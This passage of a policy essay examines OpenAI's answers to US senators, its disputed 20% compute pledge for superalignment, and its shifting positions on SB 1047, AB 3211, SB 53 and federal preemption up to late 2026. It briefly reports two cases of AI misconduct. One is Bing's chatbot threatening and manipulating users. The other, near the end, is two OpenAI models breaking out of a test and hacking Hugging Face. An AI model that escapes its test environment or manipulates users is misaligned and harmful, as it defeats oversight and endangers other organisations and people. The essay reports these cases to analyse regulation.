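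| 8 | Does it plan to involve such experts in testing and governance? | Yes |
| 9 | Will it commit to giving US agencies its next foundation model for testing before release? | No, though Altman had said elsewhere that talks were under way |
| 10 | How does it monitor released models, and what has it learned? | Nothing beyond a few malicious users it had already reported |
| 11 | Will it publish retrospective assessments of its released models' impact? | No comment, so presumably no |
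| 12 | How will it meet its commitments to the White House? | Boasts about having made them, but no plan |

Most of these grades are fair, but a few are too harsh. Mowshowitz marked OpenAI down for not giving a percentage on the first question, but the senators had asked for one only if the company did not plan to keep its promise. On retaliation, he acknowledges that Kwon pointed to the staff handbook and a new "integrity line" for complaints, which is a partial answer. OpenAI did not answer the question about cybersecurity concerns, so Mowshowitz answered yes for it, relying on Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of his own dismissal.

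OpenAI's worst evasion was about share sales, from which it had reportedly threatened to exclude people. Kwon replied that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which did not answer the senators' question. Stein-Perlman found this puzzling as well as annoying, because OpenAI had little to gain by keeping quiet. It had told its staff something about including former employees in the sales, and excluding critics would have looked terrible after Altman's public assurances.

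Kwon was clearer about non-disparagement. NDTV reported his pledge that OpenAI would not enforce such agreements against current or former employees unless the agreement was mutual. Mowshowitz had found the company's wording in May too weak, but he now accepted that it had made a hard commitment, although it could still insist on mutual agreements in future. Liz Bourgeois, a spokeswoman, went further in response to Senator Grassley's separate inquiry. She told reporters that OpenAI had "voided" the provisions for all current and former employees in May, according to the Press Herald (2024). The two statements are not quite consistent, because a company that has voided a clause has no need to reserve the right to enforce it.

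Altman wrote on 1 August that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, early access to its next foundation model. TechCrunch's headline described this as a pledge. Mowshowitz correctly pointed out that negotiating an agreement is different from having one, but he still called the talks good news. The institute announced a signed agreement on 29 August.

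Mowshowitz also gave OpenAI credit for holding back Voice Engine, which imitates voices, and Sora, which makes videos, at least partly out of concern for safety. He added that the dangers were everyday rather than catastrophic, and that OpenAI had practical reasons to wait. He acknowledged that letters from senators have no legal force and can make unreasonable demands, so a company is entitled to leave questions unanswered and accept the consequences. But he was annoyed that OpenAI had avoided so many questions without admitting it.

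### The promise of 20% of computing power

Mowshowitz made his most serious accusation about the first question, writing that OpenAI had repeated "Altman's lie" about what it had promised when it set up the Superalignment team. The original wording, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), differs from Kwon's in several ways.

| | July 2023 | Kwon's letter, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | "20% of the compute we've secured to date" | "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" |
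| Period | "over the next four years" | "over a multi-year period" |
| Purpose | "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" | "AI safety" |
| Recipients | The Superalignment team as "our chief basic research bet", with "many teams to contribute" | "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team" |

Kwon had a point about the recipients. OpenAI had said in 2023 that it expected other teams to contribute, so it had not reserved all the compute for Superalignment. Mowshowitz quoted only the announcement's opening paragraph, which mentions the new team and the 20% in one sentence, so his readers did not see the line about other teams, which supported OpenAI's answer. Stein-Perlman at first called that answer "straightforward gaslighting". He later clarified that the promise was to a field of research rather than to a team, but he still said OpenAI had violated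 the spirit of the promise.

The change of purpose, from controlling AI much smarter than people to AI safety in general, is much harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to" its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer and to prevent misuse. If the 20% covers all AI safety, those existing efforts count towards it, and the company could keep its promise without doing anything new. The senators unintentionally made this easier by citing the 2023 announcement but asking about "research on AI safety", which let Kwon answer yes to the question as worded.

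Whether this was a lie depends partly on which statement Mowshowitz meant. Kwon wrote that the commitment "was always intended" to cover the whole company. The announcement contradicts this but cannot conclusively disprove it, because it is a claim about private intentions. Altman was more careless, writing on 1 August that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. OpenAI had not said that. He also left out that the promise covered only computing power secured by July 2023, which made it sound much bigger than it was. So Mowshowitz was right that the company's account was false on the point that mattered. Calling it a lie also implies that Altman and Kwon knew it was false. That is unproven but quite likely, since they were describing their own company's best-known safety promise.

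Better evidence suggests that OpenAI was not giving the team the computing power outsiders thought it had promised. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budget rounds. Most of them said the shortage worsened after the board tried and failed to dismiss Altman in November 2023, an attempt in which the team's co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, took part. One said the shortage had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

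According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team's share was only 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. An OpenAI representative replied "That's not, like, a thing" when the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety.

Even so, OpenAI may not have broken the promise as written. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant a fifth of the computing power every year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year. The four years run until July 2027. OpenAI now has far more computing power than it had in July 2023, so a fifth of the earlier amount would be a small part of its current total.

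## OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 and the former employees' reply

Jason Kwon wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, on 21 August 2024 to oppose the bill. The letter came three weeks after Kwon answered the US senators, six days after Wiener's last large round of amendments, and shortly before the final votes in the Legislature.

### Kwon's case for federal rules

Kwon, writing for OpenAI (2024), supported the bill's goal of making sure companies develop and release frontier models, the most capable ones, safely. But he objected to California regulating these models and wanted the federal government to make and enforce the rules instead, because the models matter to national security and the country's competitiveness.

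National security was Kwon's best argument. SB 1047 dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and federal agencies have the expertise to judge those dangers and handle a crisis. Kwon expected a state regulator to compete with them for the same few experts, leaving both with too few. He also pointed out that the US had joined several international agreements on AI safety, and that how openly companies should release their models is tied to investment rules and export controls, which are not California's responsibility.

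Kwon thought a patchwork of state laws would hold back American companies, while a single set of federal rules would help the US stay ahead of China and shape global standards. He predicted that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

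Near the end of the letter, he suggested that states pass targeted laws on problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help get data centres and power plants built.

The economic warning is much weaker than the security argument. Kwon didn't identify any duty in the bill that would make an engineer leave, and the bill covered only the most expensive models.

### Wiener's answer

Wiener replied the same day, in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He took this to mean that OpenAI thought the bill's core duties were reasonable, namely safety testing and the ability to shut a model down.

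He was nearly right about the letter. Kwon objected to the roles the bill gave the state attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models, but not to anything it would require developers to do. OpenAI may still have found those requirements unworkable and chosen not to say so.

Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter, but doubted that it would. California had passed its own data privacy law because Congress had not acted, and by Kwon's reasoning Californians would still have no such protection. On national security, he cited the bill's support from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programs.

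Wiener pointed out that SB 1047 would apply to anyone doing business in California, so companies couldn't avoid it by moving their head offices to Texas. This doesn't address Lofgren's other worry, that companies would withhold their models from Californians. But OpenAI was never likely to do that, because it would have meant giving up the largest state market in the country.

### Mowshowitz's test

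Mowshowitz discussed the letter in *SB 1047: Final Takes and Also AB 3211* (August 2024). He thought OpenAI had used four pages to make one criticism, that SB 1047 was a state bill. He called this one of the best real objections to the bill and agreed that a federal law would be better. But he did not expect Congress to pass anything similar soon, and if it did, the federal law could replace California's.

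He then asked OpenAI whether it would support the same bill in Congress if the only change were to give the state's duties to the US AI Safety Institute, the standards agency NIST and the Department of Justice. If it would not, he argued, its one stated objection was not its real one. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, similarly asked Kwon to list the rules he would want to bind both OpenAI and its competitors.

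It was a good question, because Kwon had not asked Congress for any binding rule. The three federal bills he endorsed would have backed the AI Safety Institute, given researchers access to computing power and paid for AI education. None would have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model. Still, a "no" from OpenAI would not have proved bad faith, since a company can believe that a rule should be federal and still think it is a bad rule.

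### The watermarking bill

Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had contradicted itself over another California bill, AB 3211, by Assembly member Buffy Wicks. Reuters' *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (2024) reported on 26 August that OpenAI was backing it. The bill had passed the Assembly 62–0 and was awaiting a vote in the state Senate, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI supports California bill requiring AI watermarking* (2024). It did not become law.

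According to a California State Assembly analysis, an early version of the watermarking bill would have required AI companies to put hard-to-remove watermarks in everything their systems generated, including text. Mowshowitz thought that version was terrible. By late August the bill covered only images, video and audio, and its requirements were lighter. He still thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits, but no longer found it absurd to support.

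Mowshowitz offered three explanations for OpenAI's support of AB 3211: it hoped the bill would replace other bills, it expected to comply more easily than its rivals, or it actually liked the idea. To support the second explanation, he cited a watermarking tool that OpenAI had kept unreleased for about a year and considered 99.9% effective. But that tool was for text, which the bill no longer covered, and Mowshowitz did not know whether OpenAI had offered its support before or after that change. Firstpost reproduced one sentence of Kwon's letter to Wicks from Reuters. In it, Kwon wrote about "photorealistic AI-generated content", which suggests he had images in mind.

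Mowshowitz concluded, correctly, that OpenAI had no particular problem with state regulation of AI. Kwon had already said as much in his letter to Wiener, which named deepfakes as a suitable subject for state law five days before the Reuters story appeared. Mowshowitz quoted the letter's phrase about "a role for states to play" but dismissed the distinction, because AB 3211 would in practice have bound companies well beyond California, just as SB 1047 would.

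That reply weakens the patchwork argument. If conflicting state laws are a burden, so are conflicting rules on how to label images, and OpenAI was willing to risk those with AB 3211. The reply doesn't answer the argument about national security, since a state official can check the label on a picture without knowing anything secret about nerve agents. OpenAI's position on AB 3211 shows that it objected to state laws selectively, but not whether it would have backed a federal SB 1047.

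### A stronger case for Washington

Dean Ball, a technology policy writer who had opposed SB 1047 from the start, gave the specific reasons for federal control that Kwon's letter lacked. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he objected to the attorney general's right to see a developer's unredacted safety plan. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk think the tests behind such plans should be classified, because they involve knowledge of how to make weapons. A company that had done this testing with the federal government might then have to break either state or federal law.

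Federal law would prevail in such a conflict. The more likely problem is that California would have had to judge a safety plan without seeing the most important results, while a federal regulator could have seen everything.

Ball also thought the federal government should set up the new market in AI audits. He saw the bill's requirement that the Board of Frontier Models include weapons experts as a sign that the job did not belong to a state.

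These are good reasons to prefer a federal law to a state one, but weaker reasons to prefer no law, which was the realistic alternative in August 2024. Ball argued separately for having no law, because he thought governments should respond to known facts and nobody had shown models to be dangerous enough to justify the bill. He accepted that if models became that dangerous, something like the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to deal with them. His answer to Mowshowitz's question would therefore have been "not yet", and unlike Kwon, he explained what might change his mind.

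### The former employees' letter

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both signed the "right to warn" letter in June, answered their former employer within two days. One copy of their letter, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), is dated 22 August. The version they posted online, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), has the same text but is dated 23 August. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported that they had written to Wiener, but both copies are addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the two houses, Mike McGuire and Robert Rivas, who all still had decisions to make about the bill.

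Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and resigned because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop" them. The company's opposition to SB 1047 left them "disappointed but not surprised". They gave several reasons for their distrust:

- OpenAI had used its exit agreements to stop departing staff from criticising it.
- It had deployed GPT-4 in India too early, against its own safety procedures.
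- It had supplied the technology for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users and tried to manipulate them.
- It had claimed strict security despite a major breach, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns.
- Leading safety researchers had left, among them Jan Leike, who complained on his way out that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The evidence is strong for the exit agreements but weaker for the firing, where it rests on Leopold Aschenbrenner's own account. Microsoft shares the blame for Bing. Kokotajlo told Goldman that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of advanced AI were still at OpenAI. The two former employees conceded that none of these incidents had been catastrophic, but attributed this to the models' weakness so far, not to good safety processes.

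The former employees supported SB 1047 because it required published safety plans, protected whistleblowers and penalized companies that misled the public with dangerous results. The whistleblower protections were narrower than those they had asked for in June, but they presented this as a sensible balance between protecting whistleblowers and protecting trade secrets.

They also said that OpenAI's arguments "don't seem in good faith". The federal measures Kwon cited would neither protect whistleblowers nor stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. Congress had shown that it wasn't willing to pass serious AI rules, and if it ever did, it could override California's law. SB 1047 mostly required what OpenAI had already promised the White House and, at a summit in Seoul, other governments. Its main addition was to make companies show that they were keeping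 those promises.

The former employees called the predicted exodus of AI companies "contrived" and accused OpenAI of "scare tactics". They pointed out that OpenAI had made the same threat over the European Union's AI Act. In May 2023 Altman had said that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, but he took it back within days. That is a good reason to discount OpenAI's warnings, though a company leaving a market differs from engineers moving out of a state.

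But Saunders and Kokotajlo did not answer Kwon's best argument, which was about whether California could judge weapons risks and whether it would draw scarce experts away from federal agencies.

The former employees also accused Altman of inconsistency. They quoted him as saying that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation" and noted that he had called for government intervention in testimony to Congress. The quotation is from an email he sent Elon Musk in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so it is weak evidence of the company's policy in 2024. In his May 2023 testimony, which matters more, he proposed that a federal agency license the most capable models, which would have been stricter than SB 1047. Opposing a state bill doesn't contradict that proposal. But by August 2024 Kwon was recommending much milder federal measures, so the charge that OpenAI had retreated is fair.

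Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's position was "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". He said the plan was for AI companies to study the long-term risks and make voluntary commitments, which would then serve as a template for legislation.

Finally, the two men contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns, asked for amendments and then reconsidered. On the day of Kwon's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain and did not formally endorse it. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had obtained. The contrast is still fair, because Kwon's letter proposed no amendments, even though OpenAI had also talked to Wiener's staff for months.

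The letter went first to Politico, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024). An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", as Digital Trends also reported. The company again argued for federal rules over a patchwork of state laws, but did not identify what the two former employees had got wrong about its position.

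Mowshowitz gave the exchange only a few lines. He thought the former employees had made some obvious points about a company that called for regulation and then opposed it. He accepted a critic's reply that any given regulation can be bad, but repeated that OpenAI had made one specific objection and had not promised to support the bill if that problem was fixed.

### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main reason, which was different from OpenAI's, was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it followed the evidence. He also set up an expert group on frontier models, whose work Senator Scott Wiener's office later cited in support of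 SB 53, Wiener's next bill.

OpenAI's position had shifted by the time SB 53 was before the Legislature. In August 2025 Lehane (2025), its head of global affairs, no longer asked California to leave the regulation of frontier models to the federal government. Instead, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. It did not mention SB 53 by name.

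Lehane had a reasonable case for avoiding duplicate paperwork, and he repeated Kwon's point that federal agencies can run tests that require secret information. But a company can sign a code without obeying it, and OpenAI's testing agreement with the federal government was voluntary. Under his proposal, a company could have met a legal duty in California by signing an agreement it was free to leave.

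Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Like the vetoed SB 1047, it requires published safety plans, but it lacks that bill's stronger provisions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, sets out SB 53's main duties, which appear here beside those of SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Over $100 million of computing power to train the model | Developer's annual revenue of $500 million or more |
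| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Legal duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI had lobbied against it, but after the bill became law, the company said in a statement quoted by Representative Matsui's office (2025) that it was "pleased" California had created a path towards harmonisation with the federal government.

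OpenAI went much further in August 2026, after two of its models broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the incident. The company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or under evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

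This is a better test of Kwon's argument than AB 3211 was. Autonomous hacking by frontier models is the kind of national security problem he had said California should leave to federal agencies, and OpenAI was now asking California to regulate it. The company may have learned from the hack. It may also have seen an advantage. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new costs would burden smaller developers most, though he thought the protections might still be needed. Either way, OpenAI was accepting state rules while it waited for federal ones, as Wiener and Mowshowitz had urged in 2024.

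### Federal rules in December 2026

Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI has since also asked for mandatory federal rules. This partly answers Mowshowitz's question, though a company can favour binding rules in general and still oppose the ones in SB 1047. Stan also reports that OpenAI's president and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz back super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, and that these groups are campaigning for a national framework that would override state laws.

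Congress has not passed one. The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge those laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law.

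New York and Illinois have joined California in regulating frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). So the patchwork that Kwon warned about now exists, although all three states have concentrated on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte of California and the Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. A draft they circulated in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. It would let the federal government restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according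 to a summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026). In return, states could not place new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting.

Trahan proposed a different bargain on 19 November, after the Democrats had won the House. Under her "floor preemption", federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. OpenAI would get its federal rules but still be subject to California's. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.
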